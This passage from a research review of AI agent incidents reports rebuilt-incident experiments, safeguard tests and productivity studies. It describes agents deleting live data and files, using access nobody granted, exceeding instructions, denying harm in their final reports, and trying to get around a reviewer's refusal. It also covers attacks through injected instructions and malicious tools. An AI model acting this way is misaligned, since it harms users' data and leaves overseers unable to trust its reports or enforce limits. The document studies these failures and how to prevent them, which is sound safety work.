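ROGUE-AI shows a similar rise in accidents. Its eligible incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in all of 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while those with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. Developers publishing more of their own test failures could explain only part of this rise, because their evaluations supplied just 28 incidents over the whole period. At least 49 of the 77 therefore came from elsewhere, almost four times the 2025 total. Growing use remains a good explanation, since accidents should increase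 with the number of people using agents, while demonstrated attacks depend more on the number of researchers looking for flaws.

### What is known about exposure

Anthropic has published some of the best data on what agents do in routine use. For a February 2026 study, it had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that its models made for outside customers. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way.

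These figures are reassuring, but less so than they look. In the sample, 0.8% is about 8,000 irreversible actions, and a single job can involve many tool calls. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action. But irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as answering customers, so many long jobs will have none. Also, almost every email an agent sends is irreversible, and most of those emails are presumably harmless.

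Claude also had to judge reversibility from the text around each call. Whether a company can undo a deletion often depends on backups that the text doesn't mention, as PocketOS found. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true share of calls with human involvement is probably below 73%. Claude also couldn't always tell real work from tests. Nearly half the calls came from software development, where people can often restore an earlier version, so the share of irreversible actions may be higher in sales or finance. The study covers only Anthropic's models.

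A larger gap is that Anthropic counted actions but not mistakes. Dividing the 72 harms in ROGUE-AI by Anthropic's count of actions would not give a failure rate, because both numbers need to come from the same group of users. The harms involve agents from many companies over 22 months, while Anthropic's sample covers only its own customers over a much shorter time.

Anthropic could come close to measuring the rate of serious losses in Claude Code, where it can follow whole sessions. If it checked a random sample of 100,000 sessions and found no serious losses, the true rate would very probably be below about three in 100,000. Users sometimes discover a loss after the session ends, so Anthropic would also have to ask them later.

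Outsiders can't do this because they don't have the records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that incident reports rely mostly on public information, which leaves out an agent's chain of thought and browsing history. In the Registry, Kumar and colleagues could not establish what tools the agent had access to for any of their 487 records, and for 390 of them they could not tell from the sources whether a safeguard worked.

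Developers know about many more cases than they have published. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, cites an Axios report from September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behavior. Most may have harmed nobody, but they suggest the public catalogs contain a small and unrepresentative sample of such episodes.

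Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries have systems for collecting reports of near misses, but AI has no widely used one. Such a system would help developers find hazards before anyone gets hurt, but it wouldn't provide a failure rate. NASA has collected voluntary reports from aviation for decades, and it warns that they can't show how often problems occur.

### What the counts establish

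The counts are enough to show that agents cause real harm, even when no one attacks them. ROGUE-AI alone contains 62 verified cases in which an agent harmed someone without an attacker, and unreported cases would only raise the total. A few labels may be wrong, but dozens would have to be wrong to change the conclusion.

The catalogs also suggest that most failures do little damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints from users, mostly on programming sites. A language model rated 79% of them as negligible or as a minor loss that the user could recover from, and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified these reports, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues also found that most of the harm in their collection was limited or easy to repair. The true share of trivial failures may be higher, because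 few people post about a mistake they fixed in a minute.

The catalogs are most useful for deciding what to test. Kumar and colleagues compared the Registry with InjecAgent, a widely used set of 1,054 security tests for agents, all of them prompt injections. An agent could pass every test and still delete a live database that it had mistaken for a test copy. The Registry has 92 failures that involved no attacker, and a few would be enough to justify adding a test for this kind of failure, however rare it turns out to be.

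To settle whether its own agent is safe enough to release, a developer would have to publish how many tasks the agent completed, how many went wrong and how badly. We can't conclude from the 4.9-fold rise on X that agents are becoming more dangerous, or from Bordoloi's 0.4% that they are safe.

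## Rebuilding reported incidents to test their causes

A catalog entry can establish that an agent deleted a database, but the cause it gives is often the opinion of someone involved. After the Replit deletion, Jason Lemkin blamed the model, while Amjad Masad blamed the shared database. Researchers can test such explanations by recreating the situation, removing the suspected cause and seeing whether agents still do the damage. Wang, Alam and colleagues did this for 96 of the incidents in ROGUE-AI.

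### From a report to an experiment

They first write each report as a causal claim with five parts: a task, an environment, a hazard in that environment, an action by the agent and a resulting harm. In the Replit report, the task is to fix a bug, and the environment is a code repository during a freeze on changes. The hazard is a set of tests that runs on the production database. The action is running those tests, and the harm is the loss of live records.

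AI coding agents then build two offline versions of the environment. One contains the hazard. The other, the matched control, is the same except that the hazard is gone. It keeps whatever made the harmful action tempting, because if both disappeared nobody could tell which had mattered. For a given model, the effect of the hazard is:

effect = harm rate with the hazard − harm rate without it

The harm rate is the share of sessions that end in harm. Because the experimenters decide where the hazard appears, the difference in harm rates can't be due to, for example, careless companies being more likely both to share databases and to use poor models.

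In the Replit rebuild, a user reports that a demo application's search for executives is broken. The agent's standing instructions include the freeze. According to a README file, the preview, test and live versions share one database. The tests begin by recreating the table of executives, so running them to check a fix, as a programmer normally would, wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Agents lost live records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions, an estimated effect of about 50 percentage points.

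This is good evidence for Masad's explanation, since the freeze and the task were the same in both versions. But the models behind the average differed widely. GPT-5.6-luna, one of the five that Wang, Alam and colleagues tested, lost nothing in 6 main sessions or in 60 repeats, so the other four must have lost data in more than half of theirs. A more careful model might also have prevented the loss, which gives Lemkin's complaint some support.

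A program decides whether harm occurred by checking the files, database rows, payments and sent mail at the end of a session. It ignores the agent's own account, which can be unreliable. Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message left out or denied the harm in 77 of its 136 harmful sessions.

Other checks guard against a badly built experiment. A script that acts recklessly must cause harm in the incident version but not in any control, and a script that acts carefully must cause no harm in any version. A model from a different company reviews the build, which fails if it contains a rule, hint or pressure that is not in the original report.

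Each model ran each condition only three times, which is too few to judge one model on one rebuild. Even if all three incident sessions ended in harm and none of the three control sessions did, chance alone would produce that split one time in 20. Wang, Alam and colleagues therefore combine the runs of all five models. The combined results support the reported cause in 32 rebuilds and weakly suggest it in another 23.

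### How often five models repeated the harm

The five models were tested on 108 rebuilds of the 96 incidents. The table gives their harm rates over all rebuilds, then their rates when the hazard was present, first for incidents with no attacker and then for those caused by instructions in untrusted text, such as prompt injection.

| Model | With the hazard | Without it | No attacker | Untrusted instructions |
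|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 0% | 20% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 0% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 1% | 26% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 1% | 31% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 0% | 29% | 28% |

Incidents without an attacker caused more harm than untrusted instructions did with every model, though the difference was very small with DeepSeek's. But when an attack came through a malicious tool or package that the agent had installed or was using, the five models did harm in 49% to 73% of sessions.

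Wang, Alam and colleagues also report that they reproduced the harm in 96 of the 108 rebuilds, or 89%, though not all with these five models. In the main runs, at least one of the five did harm in 57 rebuilds, or 53%. The researchers then tried older and weaker models on the remaining 51, and those models did the harm in 23. Another 16 produced harm after the researchers changed the rebuilds, for example by giving the agent more turns or restoring a product detail that the incident report had left out. Changing a failed experiment until it works can produce false successes, but the controls received the same changes. On five of the rebuilds that needed changes, an older model did harm in at least half of its incident sessions and in none of 100 control sessions.

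For 89% of the reported harms, some agent could be made to repeat the harm, and for 53%, at least one of the five newer models did so without special adjustments. These percentages don't measure how likely a report is to be accurate. Twelve rebuilds never produced harm, but seven of those were based on reports with little detail about what happened before the destructive command.

A rebuild can also reproduce the harm through a different cause from the one in the real incident. The rebuild of the Lobstar Wilde transfer assumes that the agent confused units. A small older model, Llama-3.1-8B, made this mistake, while GPT-5.6-luna did not in 60 repeats. But a crash more likely caused the real transfer. The experiment therefore shows that confusing units can empty a wallet, but it doesn't establish whether that happened in this incident.

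The Medicare rebuild has a similar problem. The five models entered the restricted part of the portal in 14 of 15 incident sessions and in none of the 30 control sessions, but they used a sign-in saved in the browser, while the real agent apparently exploited a flaw that let it run instructions on the server. The rebuild is evidence that agents will use access nobody meant them to have, which is less serious than exploiting a flaw.

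### Why models explain only 2% of the variation

Differences between rebuilds explain 75% of the variance in harm rates, and differences between models explain 2%. All five models did harm in 18 rebuilds, none did in 51, and some but not all did in 39. Wang, Alam and colleagues conclude that whether an incident repeats depends mostly on its environment and task.

The choice of model still matters. Moving from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to GPT-5.6-luna would cut the rate of harm by nearly half, from 33% to 18%. The variance attributed to models is small because their average rates lie within 15 points of each other, while rates on individual rebuilds run from 0% to 100%. The standard deviation of the five averages is about 6 points. If every model always or never did harm on a given rebuild, with an overall average of 25%, the standard deviation of the rates would be about 43 points. Variance is the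 square of the standard deviation, and 6 squared is about 2% of 43 squared.

The 2% also depends on which models were included. These five date from roughly the same period and weren't the strongest available, since OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Adding much older or much better models could raise the figure. The 23 rebuilds in which only older or weaker models did harm are a sign that models have improved.

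### Newer models

Wang, Alam and colleagues later ran a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 63 of the rebuilds. It did harm in 12% of incident sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five original models on the same rebuilds. The 95% interval for its rate is 9% to 18%, so it may be no better than the best of the five. The comparison leaves out 45 rebuilds. In 30 of those, Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies, which prevent harm but also stop the agent from doing the work. A setup error removed the other 15.

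Claude Cowork, an Anthropic assistant, destroyed a user's files while reorganizing documents stored in iCloud. A computer can keep an empty placeholder for each file that iCloud stores online. The agent copied the placeholders to a new folder and then deleted the originals. In the rebuilt incident, at least four of the five earlier models repeated this mistake, but Sonnet 5.5 did not.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lets readers compare the effect of a newer model with that of better instructions on the same tasks. In the tests, agents worked in email, sales and project management software, with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. Every task could be completed safely. The confirmation policy is a text that tells the agent when to stop and get the user's approval.

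| Share of runs with a misaligned outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All types, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| All types, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorized transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

Replacing the model reduced misaligned outcomes by 82%, and giving the older model the policy reduced them by 57%. For unauthorized transactions, the policy did almost as much as the new model. A purchase is easier to recognize as something to ask about than a data leak is. The policy helped the older model less with data leaks, cutting its rate from 14.1% to 8.8%, compared with 4.3% for Astra without the policy.

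OpenAI designed these tests and trained Astra to follow such a policy, so outsiders may get weaker results. The gain was also smaller on ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. This may overstate the gain, because the flags were based on the models' chains of thought, and Astra's reveal less.

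Other tests give less reason to rely on newer models alone. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 models through 716 tasks in simulated software projects. Even the best, Claude Opus 4.6, did harm in 54.7% of the runs that counted. DeepSeek-V3.2 did harm more often than the older DeepSeek-V3 (79.6% against 72.4%). The newer version failed at far fewer tasks, and a more capable model has more opportunities to do damage.

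In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that four leading models completed 95% of 150 coding tasks on average, but did a specific unrequested harm while completing 58%. One task was to add one file's contents to another, using a script that would not add them twice if someone ran it again. An agent met that condition by emptying the source file, which a check of the combined file alone would not have revealed.

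Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which a weaker model had already done harm, so the 58% isn't a rate for ordinary work. It does show that stronger models often repeat weaker models' mistakes. Harmful completions still fell between two models from the same company, from 72% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 56% for Claude Opus 5.

### Warnings and restated rules

Wang, Alam and colleagues also changed one thing at a time in the surroundings. For each of the five models, they reran the 7 to 11 rebuilt incidents in which it most reliably did harm, adding a note, a rule or a safer option.

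| Change | Harm rate across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| A neutral note after each tool result | 83% to 98% |
| The user repeats the rule | 67% to 80% |
| A note that states the hazard | 58% to 82% |
| A note that states the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 62% for the others |
| A safe method exists, but the task doesn't mention it | 67% to 100% |
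| The task names the safe method | 17% to 60% |

The tests of rules and safe methods used only rebuilds that had a rule or a safe method, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable. But the effect of the full warning is too large to dismiss for that reason. Sonnet 4.6's harm rate was 58% when the warning stated only the hazard, and close to zero when it also stated the consequence.

Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often read about a hazard without treating it as dangerous. A model that judged their transcripts found evidence of the hazard in earlier tool results in 64 of 164 harmful sessions, but the agents did not name the hazard before acting in any of the 164. With a warning that the tests drop the production database, agents in the Replit rebuild don't have to infer the hazard themselves.

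Such a warning has limited use because somebody has to know about the hazard to write it. A team that knew its tests erased live data would move the tests instead. Warnings are more promising where a supplier knows what its own commands do. Railway, for example, could have answered the PocketOS agent's first deletion request with a warning that the backups would be deleted too.

The wording and placement of a warning probably matter too. Hu and colleagues put warning signs in README files, code comments and settings, and the models did harm in 82.5% of those runs, a higher rate than in their tests with malicious instructions or risky shortcuts. The comparison with ROGUE-AI is loose because the tasks differ, but disclosing the shared database in the README of the Replit rebuild also had little effect.

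Wang, Alam and colleagues recommend giving the warning at the moment of the harmful step, but their data only partly support this. They cut off 208 harmful sessions just before the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again, with and without a single edit to what it had read. In 19 sessions, a warning in the first tool result at least halved the harm while one in the latest result did not. The reverse was true in 6 sessions. Repeating the warning throughout a task seems safer than giving it only just before the harmful step.

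Warning some models about a hazard does not reliably stop them. In 22 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 49 harmful sessions, the model kept choosing the harmful step even when the latest result showed the hazard, and no other edit halved the harm.

Repeating a rule had much less effect than warning about a consequence. An agent under a code freeze may not treat running tests as a change. A rule that states what the agent may touch can work better. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed such a rule from 76 otherwise identical tasks, and the share of runs in which Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its instructions rose from 3.9% to 15.8%. But the benefit depends on the tasks. For GLM-4.6, it shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6 in a broader set.

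Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt the first stage of the Hugging Face attack and found that changing one line in a settings file stopped agents from posting on a shared message board, while a rule against messaging did not. Seventy agents worked on separate machines, and 35 of them lacked a key they needed. When the settings file listed the board, 11 of the 35 posted requests for their key. When the same line listed a read-only page instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running. In another run, the researchers added a rule against messaging other workers, and 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway. That run also included a sentence about scoring, so the higher share doesn't mean that the rule made agents more likely to post.

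### Asking a person first

Requiring approval eliminated the harm in ROGUE-AI. In the rebuilds with a confirmation step, none of the five models did harm in any of its 27 sessions. A simulated user approved only actions the task had called for.

It is unclear whether asking the user for confirmation makes agents finish fewer tasks. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with confirmation and 94 of 234 (40%) without any defense. Wang, Alam and colleagues suggest that the agent was left waiting for an answer, or that the user refused a step the task needed. But the other four models finished a larger share with confirmation than without. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for instance, finished 22 of 27 (81%) with confirmation and 134 of 234 (57%) without any defense. These comparisons are inconclusive because the two sets of tasks differ, and the ones with confirmation may have been easier.

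Real people are much worse at this than the simulated user. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. With an ordinary prompt that described only the next step, the volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. In a typical unsafe request, the agent asked to send a file to an approved recipient after filling the file with data that the user had said must not be sent out.

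A prompt that stated the consequence, the user's original restriction and the relevant history reduced unsafe approvals to 24%. People also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 86% instead of 92%. Most of the improvement came from having more information, since a plain chronological log of the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 33%. The further drop from organizing those facts around a consequence could be due to chance.

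If an unsupervised agent did harm in 25% of some set of tasks, reviewers who let through 55% of harmful requests would reduce that to about 14%, and reviewers who let through 24% would reduce it to about 6%. Reviewers take a median of 33 seconds per decision with the better prompt, instead of 16. For someone who receives 50 requests a day, that is 28 minutes instead of 14.

Everyday reviewers may do worse than these volunteers, who worked for only about 20 minutes and for whom every other request was unsafe. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. If an approval prompt shows only a script's name, for example, the user can't tell what the script will do.

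Refusing an agent's request doesn't always stop it either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes an interviewee who refused several requests, then watched the agent try another approach and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. When an automatic reviewer blocked an action in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none.

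### Permissions and the program around the model

Limits on what an agent can do worked nearly as well as confirmation and did not need anyone's attention. With measures such as separate production credentials, spending caps and lists of permitted actions, the five models did harm in 26 of 730 sessions, or about 4%. GPT-5.6-luna finished 57 of 120 tasks under these limits, a slightly larger share than without them, though again the tasks differ. The test probably overstates how well such limits prevent harm, because Wang, Alam and colleagues took them from the incident reports and the suppliers' own fixes, while a company setting permissions in advance doesn't know which accident it needs to prevent.

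How often an agent oversteps its instructions can depend more on the program that runs the model than on the model itself. Qu and colleagues gave the same 500 tasks to four coding agents. With Sonnet 4.6, OpenHands overstepped its instructions in 1.1% of runs and Claude Code in 27.7%. Changing the model within a single agent shifted the rate by at most 15.9 points. OpenHands tends to stop and ask before continuing, yet across the models tested it finished 75% of tasks, against 70% for Claude Code. The agents ran with their permission checks off, and the OpenHands figures exclude runs that timed out, so Claude Code's disadvantage may be smaller in supervised use.

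Hu and colleagues found much less difference between programs. They ran their models in three versions of the agent loop, and average harm stayed between 68% and 71%. Their result probably differs because swapping one loop for another has little effect unless the new loop also changes when the agent stops to ask.

Wang, Alam and colleagues checked their simple research loop against two products that people use. They ran Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on ten rebuilds of destructive incidents, unattended and with approval prompts off. Each product did harm in 3 of 30 sessions, all from the iCloud incident, which both products repeated every time. Neither lost anything in the controls. In the research loop, the same models did harm in 3 and 4 of 30 sessions.

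This is reassuring about the loop, but the products failed every run on one hazard and none on the other nine, which is different from failing 10% of the time. Three passes are also weak evidence about any one of the nine, since a product that failed half the time would still pass all three runs in one case out of eight. In the Replit rebuild, both products stopped to ask for permission because of the freeze. The iCloud placeholders gave them no such reason to stop. The placeholders also pass the checks a careful user would make, so asking the user might not have saved the files.

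### From rebuilds to ordinary use

All 108 rebuilds come from incidents in which harm or a successful attack had already occurred. The 18% to 33% is therefore the chance of harm once an agent meets a hazard of this kind. The chance in ordinary use is that figure multiplied by the share of tasks that contain such a hazard, which no one has published. If one coding task in 1,000 had tests connected to a live database, and agents wiped the data in half of those tasks, one task in 2,000 would end in data loss. If one task in 100,000 had such tests, the figure would be one in 200,000.

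Even the chance of harm given a hazard depends on the test's design. To check this, Wang, Alam and colleagues had another model rebuild 11 incidents from the records alone, without seeing the first versions. The overall harm rates were close, at 11 of 30 sessions against 11 of 33, but the two sets agreed in only 6 of the 11 cases on whether the incident repeated. The averages are therefore more trustworthy than the result for any single incident, unless that result rests on many repeats. In 7 rebuilds that produced harm, the control also differed from the incident version in more than the hazard, so part of the measured effect may have another cause.

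Models that recognized a famous incident might have behaved unusually well, but such recognition was probably rare. Three models were given the opening of each rebuild, and they identified the right incident in only 12 of the 108.

A better model makes harm less likely when a hazard is present, while separating test data from live data reduces the number of tasks that have the hazard. A company can measure how common the hazard is without running an agent, by counting how many of its projects run tests on live data.

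## What agents deliver: measured gains from their use

A company deciding whether to bar agents from its projects needs to estimate both the accidents it would avoid and the work it would lose. Many of the productivity figures people quote come from studies of other kinds of AI. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) lists well-known results, such as programmers finishing a task 56% faster and customer-support staff becoming 14% to 15% more productive, and notes that these studies tested tools that complete code or answer in a chat. An agent takes over more of the job, which can save more time but also leaves a person with more to check and repair.

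### The trial that found a slowdown

METR, the research group that compiled the list of 44 agent incidents, ran a randomized trial in the first half of 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

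Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers had predicted that it would cut their time by 24% and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had also predicted savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

These times include checking the AI's work and making the changes human reviewers asked for. Screen recordings show that programmers spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up AI output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

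Early studies generally didn't test agents, but this trial is a partial exception because Cursor already included one. However, the models are long out of date, and the setting was hard for AI because the projects averaged over a million lines of code and the programmers knew them well. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code. People who had just used the tools for many hours misjudged their effect by almost 40 percentage points, and this is the finding that has held up best.

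### Why METR could not simply repeat it

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

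METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the trial was missing more of the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they kept some tasks out. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

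Leaving out a few tasks of this kind can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All ten would take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 47%. Without the tenth task, the measured saving is zero.

The first trial had some of this problem too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. So the estimate of a 19% slowdown may have been too pessimistic even for early 2025.

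Agents also make it harder to record the time spent on each task. A developer may start an agent on one task and work on another until it finishes, and it isn't obvious which task that time should count toward.

A refusal to work without AI is weak evidence of how much time it saves. Some developers in the first trial found working with AI less tiring, and most believed it made them faster when it was slowing them down. But the second trial doesn't rule out a large gain, and METR stopped treating that trial as a reliable measure.

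Other methods give much higher numbers. In a METR (2026) note, a language model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven staff members and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimates implied time savings of 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats this range as a soft upper limit and puts the true gain substantially lower. One likely reason is that AI changes which tasks people choose, which is why METR's survey of 349 technical workers (2026) asks about the value of work instead of its speed. If an agent takes ten minutes to build a dashboard that would have taken a researcher a day by hand, it saves her a day only if she would otherwise have built it.

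### Newer agents in software

METR has since tried a design that gives every participant an AI model, so that nobody has reason to refuse. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, gave each participant eight hours to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes (further trains) a language model. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that others reached in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8 times.

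The eight hours included the time participants spent checking the agent's work, but not the time somebody might later need to spend on repairs. The comparison is between two models, so it doesn't show how much either adds over working alone. A program's running time is also easy for an agent to measure and improve, unlike, for example, the design of a new product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) covers two years of ordinary work at a software company. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told engineers to double their output within twelve months, and the company gave them Cursor and Claude Code without usage limits. It measured output as accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer per month. Human review became the bottleneck.

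The study had no comparison group, and three stronger models came out while it was running, so it can't separate the effect of the agents from the effect of the order to double output. The target also leaves out the time colleagues spend on reviews, and an engineer can meet it by splitting one change into two. Becker and colleagues avoided the splitting problem in 2025 by defining each task before randomly assigning it to a condition.

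The largest recent claim concerns AI research itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined how much AI was speeding up the company's work. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. But the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

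### Customer service at Taobao

The clearest comparison between an agent and people doing the same job comes from Taobao, the Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an experiment that Alibaba ran for 17 days in August 2024. Of 647 customer-service workers, 302 were randomly assigned to supervise an agent that handled standard problems, while they continued to handle all other chats themselves. The other 345 handled all their chats without the agent. The study covers 680,676 chats, of which only 5.8% were standard enough for the agent.

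Standard chats were 16.8% shorter in the group with the agent, but their ratings from customers were 0.412 points lower on a five-point scale. Customers were about as likely as before to contact Taobao again about the same problem within a week. Chat length covers the whole chat, including the time a worker spent taking over from the agent, but it doesn't separately count the attention workers gave to chats they only watched.

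Results depended heavily on how the agent's part ended. The table compares each group of chats with similar chats that people handled from the start.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | 0.858 lower | No clear change |
| Software detected a problem the agent couldn't solve | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
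| The worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 0.524 lower | 3.2 points lower, but possibly by chance |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 0.928 lower | 6 points higher |

All the time saved came from the third of chats that the agent finished alone. In the other two thirds, the customer would have finished sooner by starting with a person. The chats the agent handed over may have been harder in ways the matching couldn't account for, which would exaggerate the delay.

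Workers wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions when they took over from an agent that had already frustrated the customer. Wang and colleagues suggest the workers saw little hope of rescuing these chats. Ratings also fell sharply when the agent finished a chat alone, though customers didn't come back more often. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to how the agent communicated, so a customer can apparently get an answer that works and still dislike the experience.

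The workers with the agent also did slightly better on the chats it never touched. These chats became 1.8% shorter and earned ratings 0.091 points higher, and the workers switched away from them less often. By a rough calculation, these chats contributed about 1.7 percentage points to the overall saving, compared with 1.0 from the agent's own chats, because they made up 94.2% of the total. Any time the workers spent watching the agent therefore didn't outweigh the relief it gave them.

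The average length of all chats fell by 3.2%, or about 15 seconds out of almost eight minutes, and ratings and repeat contacts did not change significantly. The agent dates from 2024. A current one would probably finish more chats without human help, but it is less certain that customers would like it any better.

### From a faster task to a firm's accounts

Business-wide figures look modest beside some of these results. In the US, 25.0% of business establishments use AI, and 28.2% expect to within six months, according to Census Bureau figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Only 37% said AI had added anything to their organization's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier, while 80% said it had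 made them personally more productive.

Neither survey separates agents from other AI. The Census question, quoted in Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, asked whether a business had used AI in any of its functions in the last two weeks and gave machine learning and voice recognition as examples. A shop that used a voice-recognition program once would count the same as a company running hundreds of agents. Because of an executive order, the question has said "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" since October 19, but it still covers forecasting and data analysis as well as agents.

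McKinsey asks about agents separately, and 40% of respondents in organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were using them at scale in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. But the profit question covers all AI, so the survey can't show how much of the 37% is due to agents.

The surveys also sample different firms. Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents report regular AI use in their organizations, and more than a third work for companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. The Census sample represents the whole economy, in which most firms are small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the start of the year, but those firms employed 32% of workers.

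A firm can use agents that save time and still see no profit from them. Suppose a new version of a program takes ten weeks, three of them spent writing code and seven on planning, review and testing. An agent that halves the writing time saves a week and a half, or 15%. If it also produces more code than reviewers can get through, the saving shrinks. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which developers with AI wrote much more code but didn't release correspondingly more software.

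The firm also has to turn saved time into money, by selling more or paying less. Alibaba paid its workers per chat, and a standard chat counted toward their pay whether the agent or the worker handled it, so shorter chats did not by themselves reduce what it paid per chat. Agents also cost money to run, and one in five of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had limited their use of AI.

Many firms also use AI for only a small part of their work. In the Census working paper, 57% of adopters used it in three or fewer business functions. At Taobao, an agent that shortened its own chats by 16.8% could directly reduce the total by only about 1%.

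Some savings do show up in company accounts. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organizations had decided not to buy a piece of software because they could build it with coding agents. Those organizations avoid the purchase price, but they have to maintain what they build.

All of these surveys rely on people's impressions. METR's first trial is a good reason to distrust the 80% who feel more productive, but also to be cautious about the 37%, since an executive who can't see what profits would have been without AI is guessing too. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, and nine in ten reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. They could easily miss a saving of a few percent in one department.

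### Who gains, and what a delay would cost

Much of the benefit seems to go to a small group of firms. Only 6% of McKinsey's respondents attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its value significant. Almost three quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned their work around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. McKinsey, which sells advice on such redesigns, presents this as a lesson for other firms, but successful firms may simply adopt new tools sooner. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) found that early adopters of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, were larger and hired more people each month before Copilot existed.

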